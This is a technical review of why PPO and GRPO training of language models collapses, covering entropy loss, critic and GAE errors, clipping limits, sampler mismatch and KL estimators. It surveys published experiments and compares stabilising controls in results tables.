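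| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Clip-Cov removed only 0.02% of tokens but changed the whole course of the policy's entropy. This supports the covariance explanation more strongly than a correlation could. But it does not prevent every collapse. In one of Verma's runs with Clip-Cov, scores improved early, but the responses later shrank. In another run, without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

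Li and colleagues control entropy by choosing which responses to learn from. When entropy falls below a target range, their method, Entrocraft, discards responses with positive advantages. When entropy rises above the range, it discards those with negative advantages. The best schedule they tested started with a high target and lowered it slightly at a constant rate. With Entrocraft, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and training kept producing gains for up to four times as long. Repeated attempts help only if they differ, so the most relevant result for variety is that the share of AIME 2025 problems the policy solved at least once in 32 attempts was 50% higher than the baseline's.

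Chen and colleagues instead vary the clipping range with each token's probability, so that rare tokens have more room to rise and common ones have less. They also change the limits during training. One schedule first raises entropy to encourage exploration and then lowers it to make the policy more reliable.

### From checkable answers to human preferences

None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. Most used GRPO on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Cui and colleagues chose such tasks to avoid reward hacking.

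The mathematics of the loop applies to any reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the natural-gradient version of the covariance formula for complete responses and uses it to analyse a reward unrelated to correctness, the policy's own average log-probability per token. Likely responses then earn the highest rewards by definition, so every update lowers entropy. A preference model that favours predictable text would have a similar but weaker effect. The asymmetry of clipping also applies whatever the reward, because it depends only on a token's probability and the clipping range.

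It is unclear whether likely responses to ordinary chat prompts also tend to have higher advantages. If they don't, entropy might not fall as it does in training on mathematics. Small differences between the learned rewards for equally good responses could also slow or speed up the loop.

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which most of these experiments left out. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning must move far from its starting point. The penalty counteracts the loop, but only weakly at first. In the three-answer example, a penalty with a β of 0.05 would lower the common answer's reward by only 0.006 points after the first step, compared with that answer's advantage of 0.3. When Cui and colleagues tried a KL penalty, it stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

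The closest evidence from RLHF is Kirk and colleagues' finding that PPO made summaries much more alike even when the reward models were barely better than chance. The feedback loop and sampling noise could each help explain this, but the experiment tested neither.

Cui and colleagues' fitted law is the result least likely to carry over to training with a learned reward. It implies that performance rises steadily towards a ceiling as entropy falls towards zero, but Gao and colleagues found that under a learned reward, true quality peaks and then declines as the policy moves further from its starting point. A policy could therefore keep losing entropy long after its answers had started to get worse.

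## How critic errors and oversized updates break a run

PPO can ruin a policy even when every reward is correct. The critic may credit the wrong tokens, or a few updates may change the policy far more than clipping should allow. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and search tasks where a program checks the answer, which largely rules out reward model errors as the cause.

### How the final reward reaches early tokens

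PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). For each token t, GAE first measures how the critic's outlook changed:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_(t+1) − V_t

Here r_t is the token's reward, V_t is the critic's prediction of future reward just before the token, and V_(t+1) is its prediction just after. The discount γ reduces the value of later rewards, but RLHF normally sets it to 1. The advantage then adds the changes at later tokens, with shrinking weights:

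A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier three-token answer, "Canberra" had a reward of −0.07, the full stop 0 and the end marker 1.55. Suppose the critic predicted 1.0 before "Canberra", 1.2 after it and 1.3 after the full stop. The three values of δ are 0.13, 0.10 and 0.25. With λ at 0, the advantage of "Canberra" is its own δ, 0.13. With λ at 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the total reward minus the first prediction, or 0.48. With λ at 0.95, it is 0.45.

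A lower λ makes advantages less noisy, because they depend less on whatever happened later in the response. It also makes them depend more on the critic. A reward paid at the last token enters the advantage of a token n places earlier with a weight of λ^n:

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.007 | 1 |

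The usual GAE λ of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout a run. In a long response, this setting makes PPO score an early token almost entirely by whether the critic's predictions rise over the next few dozen tokens. This is harmless if the critic is accurate, because its predictions already reflect the final reward. If the critic is wrong, the actual outcome has too little influence on the early tokens' scores to correct the mistake.

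The critic's training has the same weakness. Its target for each token is normally its current prediction plus the advantage, which is computed with the same λ. When λ is 0.95, the critic therefore learns the value of early tokens mainly from its own later predictions.

### A critic that starts out wrong

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a collapse to these weaknesses. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. Following common RLHF practice, they set λ to 0.95 and started the critic as a copy of a reward model. The policy's responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and its scores fell.

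Nothing in the program that checked the answers favored short ones, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages. Tokens near the start of a response had systematically higher advantages than later ones. They attribute this to the critic having started as a reward model. A reward model is trained to score complete responses, so it tends to give a fragment a low score that rises as the response nears its end. When it serves as the critic, almost every token looks like an improvement, and these false improvements add up. If the prediction rises spuriously by 0.01 per token, a token far from the end gains about 0.2 in advantage, while the second-to-last token gains only 0.01.

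Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy therefore came to favour early tokens and ended its responses sooner. That last step is an inference, but correcting the critic did stop the shortening. Their first remedy, value pretraining, freezes the policy while the critic learns to predict the actual final rewards of the policy's responses. After 100 steps of PPO, the policy solved 20.6% of AIME problems if the critic had 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% if it had 100. With 150 steps the score fell to 25.1%, possibly because the critic had overfitted.

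The second remedy, Decoupled-GAE, uses separate values of λ. The critic trains with λ at 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength, while the policy keeps a lower λ to limit noise. The combined method is called Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). These are the results with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME, average attempt | AIME, solved at least once in 32 attempts |
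|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 76.6% |

With twice the context length, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. PPO trailed GRPO with value pretraining alone and beat it only with both remedies together.

The evidence for separate λ values is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues also kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the policy's. The AIME score was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The last figure matches the score in the table for VC-PPO without separate values, so the two rows may describe the same run, with λ at 1 for both networks. If so, the drop from 41.9% to 29.4% shows the effect of noisy policy updates and is little evidence of how much harm comes from training the critic at 0.95.

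The prediction that GAE subtracts, V_t, adds no bias to the policy gradient, however wrong it is. When λ is below 1, the advantage also contains later predictions, and errors in those can bias the gradient. Yuan and colleagues' statement that an arbitrary critic adds no bias is therefore too broad. Their own failed run shows how much damage the later predictions can do.

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter rule for training agents, that both γ and λ must stay at 1 when PPO treats each token as an action. In responses of thousands of tokens, according to the paper, even a tiny reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and training diverges. The better results at 0.95 and 0.99 came from runs whose critic was pretrained and also trained with λ at 1, which may make a lower λ safe for the policy. *Turn-PPO* also reports that the critic needed a learning rate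 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training could stall or diverge.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from late 2026, still trains the critic with λ at 1, both for ordinary PPO and for the variant it proposes.

Even in a chat answer of a few hundred tokens, the reward fades almost completely when GAE's λ is 0.95. Yet PPO has often worked in RLHF with that setting and a critic copied from the reward model, so a fading reward alone doesn't cause collapse. The damage in Yuan and colleagues' run also depended on a critic that was wrong in a consistent direction and a task that needed long responses.

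### Why clipping does not bound the ratio

Clipping sets no firm limit on the probability ratio ρ. It removes a token's gradient once the ratio has moved too far in the direction the token's advantage favours, but it does not pull the ratio back. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can push the ratio further, as can the optimiser's momentum from earlier steps.

Before PPO became common in language models, researchers had noticed that clipping does not keep the probability ratios between the new and old policies within the clipping range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports ratios above 4 in practice. It also proves that a ratio outside the range can move further out, because the rest of the objective may still push it in that direction. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) shows that keeping every ratio between 0.5 and 2 would effectively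 limit the distance between the two policies, but clipping alone does not guarantee even this wider range.

Negative advantages cause a different problem. If a token has an advantage of −1 and its ratio has risen to 10, the clipped product is −1.2 and the unclipped one is −10, and PPO uses the smaller, −10. The gradient points the right way, towards making the token less likely, but its size is proportional to the ratio:

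gradient of ρ · A = ρ · A · ∇ ln π

Suppose updates for other tokens have raised a sampled token's probability from 0.02 to 0.2. Its probability ratio is now 10, so it has ten times the weight it had when the policy sampled it. A few such tokens can dominate an update, and the resulting jump in the policy can push other tokens' ratios out of range.

### Collapse without a KL penalty

In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) blame this one-sided clipping for several collapsed runs. They trained QwenVL2.5-7B, a model that handles both images and text, on about 15,600 mathematics problems with GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, none of which uses a critic. All three runs used PPO's clipped objective without a KL penalty towards the reference model. The ratios became unstable and all three runs collapsed partway through, as did a run of GRPO without clipping.

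Two changes kept GRPO from collapsing. One was dual clipping, which also caps the ratio at 3 when the advantage is negative. A token above the cap contributes no gradient, however, so the policy may not learn to avoid it. The other was a penalty on policy drift, the KL divergence between the policy that sampled the batch and the updated policy. Unlike clipping, this penalty pulls a large ratio back.

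The method that Liu and colleagues propose, Clipped Policy Gradient Optimization with Policy Drift (CPGD), replaces ρ in the objective with ln ρ. The gradient is then A · ∇ ln π, which does not grow with the ratio. CPGD keeps clipping and adds the drift penalty. In shorter runs, Liu and colleagues scored each method on six benchmarks relative to the original model, which has a score of 1:

| Method | Gradient grows with the ratio | Clipping | Overall score |
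|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |
| RLOO | Yes | Yes | 1.01 |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | 1.06 |
| Plain policy gradient | No | No | 0.89 |
| Policy gradient with clipping | No | Yes | 1.11 |
| CPGD | No | Yes | 1.11 |

The plain policy gradient avoided unstable ratios but collapsed in another way. The model's responses shrank to trivial outputs, such as an opening reasoning marker with nothing after it, which still earned credit for correct formatting. Clipping prevented this while affecting only about 1% of ratios, so it is a useful restraint even though it doesn't set a firm limit.

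Liu and colleagues argue that removing the KL penalty exposed the weakness of clipping. But they did not rerun the three methods that collapsed with the penalty added, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have prevented the collapse. Adding it to CPGD, which was already stable, lowered the overall score from 1.11 to 1.05.

### When sampling and training software disagree

A ratio can also be wrong before the policy has changed. Large systems usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another. Both use the same model weights but give slightly different probabilities. The programs may add the same numbers in different orders, and because computers round the result of each addition, the totals can differ.

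*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the difference between each token's two log-probabilities. The average was small, but in some batches the largest difference was close to 1 nat. A difference of that size gives a probability ratio of about 2.7 or 0.37, far outside the usual clipping range.

To test whether such differences matter, the paper introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match those of the training program exactly. The first experiment used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes one update per batch and uses no ratio. With vLLM as the sampler, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training remained stable, and the reward reached 0.753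 and the AIME score 0.534. Only the sampler differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that small numerical differences alone can cause collapse.

The second experiment used GRPO, which needs each token's old probability for the ratio. Software can obtain it in two ways, and both failed with a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

- The training program can recalculate the old probabilities. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.
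- The sampler can pass on the probabilities it used. The reward fell to about 0.4 but did not reach zero.

With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93.

Recalculating the token probabilities hides the mismatch, because every ratio starts at 1 even though the tokens came from a slightly different distribution. The resulting updates were skewed, especially for tokens with negative advantages. Using the sampler's probabilities corrects the starting ratio, but the gradient still improves the policy only as the training program computes it, so some of the changes do not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantages, compared with none when VeXact was used.

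Monitoring may not reveal the problem in time. When the training program recalculated the probabilities, estimates of the KL divergence between the old and updated policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

One bad token may be enough to start a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but only about 0.01 in the training program. A ratio computed with the sampler's probability would start at 0.025 for such a token. For other tokens in the same response, the two programs' probabilities differed by only about 0.001. As the large mismatches became more common, gradients surged and entropy rose sharply, so this collapse produced noise instead of near-identical answers. Strict filtering of the affected data prevented the collapse, after several other remedies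 had only delayed it.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch can also change during training, and that lowering the learning rate on a suitable schedule keeps it at a safe level. The size of the updates therefore matters as well as the precision of the software. These experiments used checkable rewards, but RLHF with PPO has the same weakness whenever sampling and training run in separate programs.

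### Representation collapse outside language

The policy network can also lose its ability to tell situations apart. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied this in PPO agents that played six Atari games and controlled four kinds of simulated body. The study measured the rank of the outputs of each policy network's last hidden layer, which form the network's internal description of a situation. Rank here is the number of independent dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation between situations.

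The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight combinations of body and network type. Performance collapsed in three of the games and with three of the four bodies. Taking more passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner, but with enough training it happened at every setting.

The collapsed policies had high entropy. Almost all the neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the network gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every situation. This would look like healthy exploration to someone measuring only entropy. The policies also did not recover, because the networks had largely lost the ability to learn new targets.

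Clipping failed to prevent this, and Moalla and colleagues explain why with a small mathematical example. Clipping stops updates from one situation once the ratio there reaches its limit, but updates from other situations can still change the policy there. Suppose a network has only one working neuron, which outputs 1 in situation x and 2 in situation y. The policy chooses between two actions, and the preferred one starts at 50% in both situations. Updates from y stop when the preferred action's probability there reaches 60%, a ratio of 1.2. Its probability in x is then only about 55%, so updates from x continue. By the time it reaches 60% in x, it has reached 69% in y, a ratio of 1.38, which is well over the limit even though clipping worked as designed in each situation.

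Moalla and colleagues' remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization, penalises changes in the network's internal values between the sampling policy and the updated one. It kept the rank of the network's representation higher and the probability ratios closer to the clipping range, and it prevented the performance collapse in two Atari games. This supports a link between the representation and the failure of clipping, although they say the link holds mainly around the time of collapse.

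The networks in these experiments were small, had no normalisation layers, and were not transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A pretrained language model also starts with much richer representations of its input. Updates for one prompt affect others in a language model, but these experiments do not show that the rank of its representations collapses in the same way.

### When the critic protects a run

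Since a bad critic can ruin a run, removing it might seem safer. Several experiments with agents suggest the opposite. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared GRPO and PPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They also tested turn-PPO, which treats a whole reply as one action, so that the critic estimates a value for each turn instead of each token. The table gives average rewards:

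| Task and model | GRPO | PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Neither removing GRPO's KL penalty nor changing how it scales advantages prevented the crashes. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to noisy advantages and partly to the fact that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes a good first move and then fails, GRPO penalises the good move too. A critic can detect that the first move improved the agent's chances of success.

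Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found evidence of this in models that answer questions with a search engine. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. Penalising these attempts also made the correct searches less likely. The probability of correct responses stagnated and then declined while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, this probability dropped sharply, gradients exploded and the run collapsed. GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they trained.

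A penalty on certain updates can also protect a run without a critic. Deng and colleagues added one to GRPO that applies only when an update lowers the total probability of an action in a response that scored average or above. This stabilised training in all four models. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0%, above the 43.1% that PPO achieved in earlier work.

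That PPO result comes from Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*. They found that GRPO learned faster, because PPO's critic needed time to become useful, but that GRPO's reward later collapsed while PPO remained stable. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, report the opposite for a similar search agent. Their PPO runs often broke down after a promising start. Reward and entropy fell together, and the policy produced repetitive or nonsensical text, while GRPO improved steadily. Both teams tested their models on the same seven benchmarks:

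| Qwen2.5 model | Search-R1, PPO | Search-R1, GRPO | ReSeek, PPO | ReSeek, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 43.1% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 39.6% |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 38.5% | 39.6% | 39.5% | 42.3% |
| 3B, base | 30.3% | 31.2% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| 3B, instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 33.6% | 32.4% | 34.8% |

Even in *Search-R1*, GRPO scored slightly higher with three of the four models. According to Deng and colleagues, those scores come from the best version saved before each collapse. PPO's advantage there was mainly stability, which matters most when nobody knows when to stop a run. *R-Search* (2025) also found that GRPO generally outperformed PPO on search tasks, and attributes this to PPO's critic being unstable early in training.

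Critic settings may explain much of the disagreement. Li, Tang and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95, so the final reward had a weight of about 0.002 only 100 tokens before the end. They also report a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with no higher rate for the critic. Li, Zhou and colleagues, whose PPO runs were stable, kept γ and λ at 1 for token-level PPO and gave the critic ten times the policy's learning rate.

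## Controls that keep PPO stable

PPO collapses for several reasons, so no single safeguard prevents every kind of collapse. Some controls limit how far the policy can move, while others make its updates less noisy or improve the critic. Each has a cost:

| Control | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalisation and clipping | Extreme scores that drive large updates | Hides how much better the best responses are |
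| KL penalty | Exploitation of the reward model, loss of fluency | Also holds back useful changes |
| Entropy bonus | Narrowing | Hard to tune, and does not keep text natural |
| Advantage normalisation | Updates that vary in size between batches | Magnifies trivial differences when all responses are about equally good |
| Larger batches | Sampling noise | More text to generate for each update |
| Moving reference model | A KL penalty that holds the policy too close to its start | No firm limit on total drift |
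| Critic pretraining | Misleading advantages early in training | Extra computation before the policy starts to learn |

### Rescaling and clipping

Zheng and colleagues tested many of these controls on their 7-billion-parameter chat model. Training followed the same path with or without reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running standard deviation. This makes sense if the problem lies in the reward model, because an overrated response still ranks highest after every score is divided by the same number.

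Normalisation also subtracts the average reward, and clipping then caps the result. A response that scores far above average therefore receives no more reward than one moderately above it, so extreme exploitation brings less reward. As described earlier, a tight cap only delayed collapse. Looser caps let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training, though not necessarily better answers.

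Clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune. It also conflicted with clipping the critic's loss, so Zheng and colleagues advise against combining these adjustments freely. Changing the clipping range in PPO's objective made little difference, and no setting stabilised training as well as a KL penalty.

### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Of the constraints that Zheng and colleagues tried, only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, whereas Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen little effect. The two weights are not directly comparable, because a penalty's strength depends on the scale of the rewards, but a KL penalty can clearly be too weak to matter.

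Larger weights on the KL penalty kept the policy closer to the reference model and lowered its reward. The loss of reward may be small for chat models, since Zheng and colleagues found that answers could improve greatly while the KL divergence stayed close to zero. The penalty can affect reward over-optimisation much as early stopping does, as Gao and colleagues found.

It is difficult to choose β before a run. Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training. Lambert gives their rule:

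e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the divergence is twice the target, e is at its limit of 0.2 and β grows by 2% per update, which would double it after about 35 such updates. If the divergence is below the target, β shrinks. These adjustments bring runs with different random seeds to about the same final divergence, which makes the runs easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the target.

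A KL penalty can also be stricter than necessary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, object that it makes the policy copy the overall shape of the reference distribution. Avoiding collapse only requires keeping valid alternatives reasonably likely, so they propose a constraint that does this instead.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens and needs no reference model. Zheng and colleagues had to limit the bonus with a threshold, and changing it by only 10% made training fail. Even when the bonus worked, it had no obvious advantage over a KL penalty, which they recommend instead.

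### PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues combined the most useful controls in PPO-max:

- It normalises rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, then clips them.
- It subtracts a KL penalty from the reward.
- It starts the critic as a copy of the reward model and trains it before the policy begins to change. Yuan and colleagues later used the same kind of pretraining for long reasoning.
- It limits the overall size of each gradient.
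- It keeps only a small buffer of sampled responses, so the policy learns from recent text.
- It clips the critic's loss.
- It mixes in ordinary language-model training on pretraining text, to reduce the loss of general abilities.

Pretraining the critic made training more stable, although critics initialized from the reward model and from the supervised model eventually gave similar results. Limiting the gradient made no clear difference. Supervised fine-tuning before PPO was essential because the policy's language ability deteriorated severely when it started directly from the pretrained model.

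PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. In human comparisons on English prompts about harmlessness, evaluators preferred its answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness, they preferred PPO-max 44% of the time and the supervised model 30%. PPO lowered scores on C-Eval, a Chinese test of knowledge and reasoning, but mixing in pretraining text made the drop smaller.

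Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability more than peak performance. They did not study how the results change with model size or measure whether PPO-max preserved the variety of answers to a single prompt.

### Less noisy updates and a moving reference

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues added three controls to PPO one after another. They trained CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems with three levels of difficulty. A program that passed all the tests earned a reward of 10, and any other program earned 0. The table shows the share of problems that each version solved with five attempts:

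| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Baseline PPO cut the success rate on introductory problems by more than half. The reward came from tests, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the drop.

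Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If five advantages are 8, −2, −2, −2 and −2, their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 4, so they become 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. This keeps a batch with unusually large advantages from changing the policy much more than other batches. On introductory problems, normalisation recovered almost all of the lost performance.

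Larger batches reduce the sampling noise in each update. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical error in the average gradient. Sampling noise can also reduce variety, as described earlier, so larger batches may help with narrowing.

The third change replaces the frozen reference model with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

If η is 0.99, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each update. When the policy moves at a steady speed, the reference follows about 100 updates behind. The KL penalty then limits how quickly the policy changes but no longer keeps it close to its starting point. A moving reference suits programming problems with reliable tests. With a learned reward model, it could let the policy drift slowly into responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

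Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive a condition for a moving reference to remain stable:

α · β · λ_max < 1 + η

Here α is the learning rate, and λ_max measures how sharply the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Above the limit, each correction towards the reference policy overshoots by more than the last. A KL penalty can therefore cause instability if it is too strong for the step size. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the policy's sensitivity change slowly.

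Xu, Fu and colleagues found similar improvements on CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems. Baseline PPO raised the share of problems solved with 10 samples from 0.9% to 4.3%, but lowered the share solved with 1,000 samples from 12.0% to 7.7%. A narrower range of outputs would produce this pattern, because extra samples help less when they are similar. With all three controls, the share solved with 1,000 samples rose to 21.4%.

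The controls mattered much less for chat. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a separate reward model scored the supervised version of Llama-2-7B at 0.532. Baseline PPO raised the score to 0.706, and PPO with all three controls raised it to 0.718.

### Filtering unreliable updates

Some newer controls replace or supplement PPO's clipping. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, well outside the usual clipping range, although only 0.1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total probability but stays within the range. The paper proposes DPPO, which blocks updates based on an estimate of how much the whole distribution has changed. DPPO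 was more stable than GRPO and learned faster when used to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the AI company DeepSeek, describes a filter that discards whole responses during GRPO training. It discards a response only if its advantage is negative and the current policy's probabilities differ too much from those the sampling software recorded. The filter therefore covers both outdated samples and mismatches between the sampling and training programs. DeepSeek found that it stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

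### Estimating the KL penalty

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from sampled tokens. Let w be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Two common estimators are

K1 = −ln w

K3 = w − 1 − ln w

In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. K1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both estimators average 0.37 nats, the true divergence. K3 is never negative and often varies less between samples.

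Training requires the gradient of that average, which has two parts because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each sampled response and how often each response appears. The software captures only the first part if the estimate is a term in the loss, and the policy gradient captures only the second if the estimate is deducted from the reward.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using RLOO and β from 0.05 to 1. The second column below gives the penalty's average gradient with respect to A's logit in the two-response example. The correct value is 0.20, and a positive value means that the penalty lowers A's probability, as it should.

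| Estimator and position | Gradient in the example | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss only adds noise, because the contributions from A and B cancel out on average. Putting K3 in the reward is worse here, because its largest penalty falls on B, which the policy has almost stopped producing, so PPO would make B even rarer. K1 is negative for B, so subtracting it from the reward gives B a bonus and makes it more common.

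K3 in the loss pulls the policy in the right direction, but the pull can be extreme. If the policy's probability of B fell to 0.001, w would be 500, and a single sample of B would have a weight of about 500 in the gradient. To prevent this, *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the token's probability ratio. The gradient then includes both parts, and in the example it has the correct value, 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The weight on the rare sample falls from about 500 to ln 500, or about 6.2.

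Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, the relative gain for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. But K1 in the reward left Qwen with lower entropy, a sign of less varied outputs.

Smaller values of β generally gave higher accuracy, and in a separate test on code reasoning, training with no KL penalty worked best. The penalty was more useful when the policy learned from outdated samples. In those runs, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

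Zhang and Ba recommend applying the penalty to each token in the loss, with an estimator that gives the correct gradient for each token. A penalty in the reward also penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token, which they found unhelpful for long reasoning with reliable rewards. Their method raised GRPO's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 29.7% to 45.8%, but it also used a moving reference model, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the estimator.

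Neither study used PPO with a learned reward model. InstructGPT's PPO puts K1 in the reward, so these estimator errors are more likely to affect newer methods such as GRPO, which puts K3 in the loss. They can also affect PPO if someone changes the estimator without considering whether it is used in the reward or the loss.

### Keeping the supervised model's answers available

Most of these controls aim to prevent a run from failing and do not directly measure whether the policy keeps its range of answers. *Escaping Policy Contraction* (2026) proposes measuring this with the Support Retention Ratio (SRR), the share of the supervised model's responses that still have a non-negligible probability after reinforcement learning.

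If "non-negligible" means a probability of at least 0.01, only C meets the threshold under the optimal policy in the earlier three-response example with β at 0.1. The SRR is then 0.1, which is C's share of the reference model's responses. With β at 1, all three responses meet the threshold and the SRR is 1. This test is more useful than checking whether a response has any probability at all, but the result depends on the threshold. A threshold is harder to set for long responses because each exact sequence of tokens has a tiny probability, even under a varied policy.

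The paper's method, Contraction-Aware PPO (CaPPO), calculates separate gradients for reward, entropy and KL divergence. It then finds the weighted average of the three that has the smallest length. A small enough step in that direction improves all three objectives, unless they conflict so strongly that the average is zero. A controller also steers the policy towards a chosen level of token entropy.

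The experiments covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset. Compared with ordinary PPO, CaPPO raised the win rate by 2 to 4 percentage points and the SRR by 0.2 to 0.3. The gains persisted under different sampling settings and reward scales. The higher SRR is expected, because CaPPO directly optimises entropy and closeness to the supervised model. The higher win rate is more informative, because it suggests that PPO removes more variety than it needs to in order to improve answers.

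### How much of the problem is tuning

Poor tuning explains many sudden losses of performance. Xu, Fu and colleagues turned a large loss into a gain with three changes that kept the basic PPO algorithm. Smaller models benefited less. Tuning prevented serious damage to a 7-billion-parameter model but did not improve it. The model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems with tuned PPO, compared with 30.0% after supervised fine-tuning.

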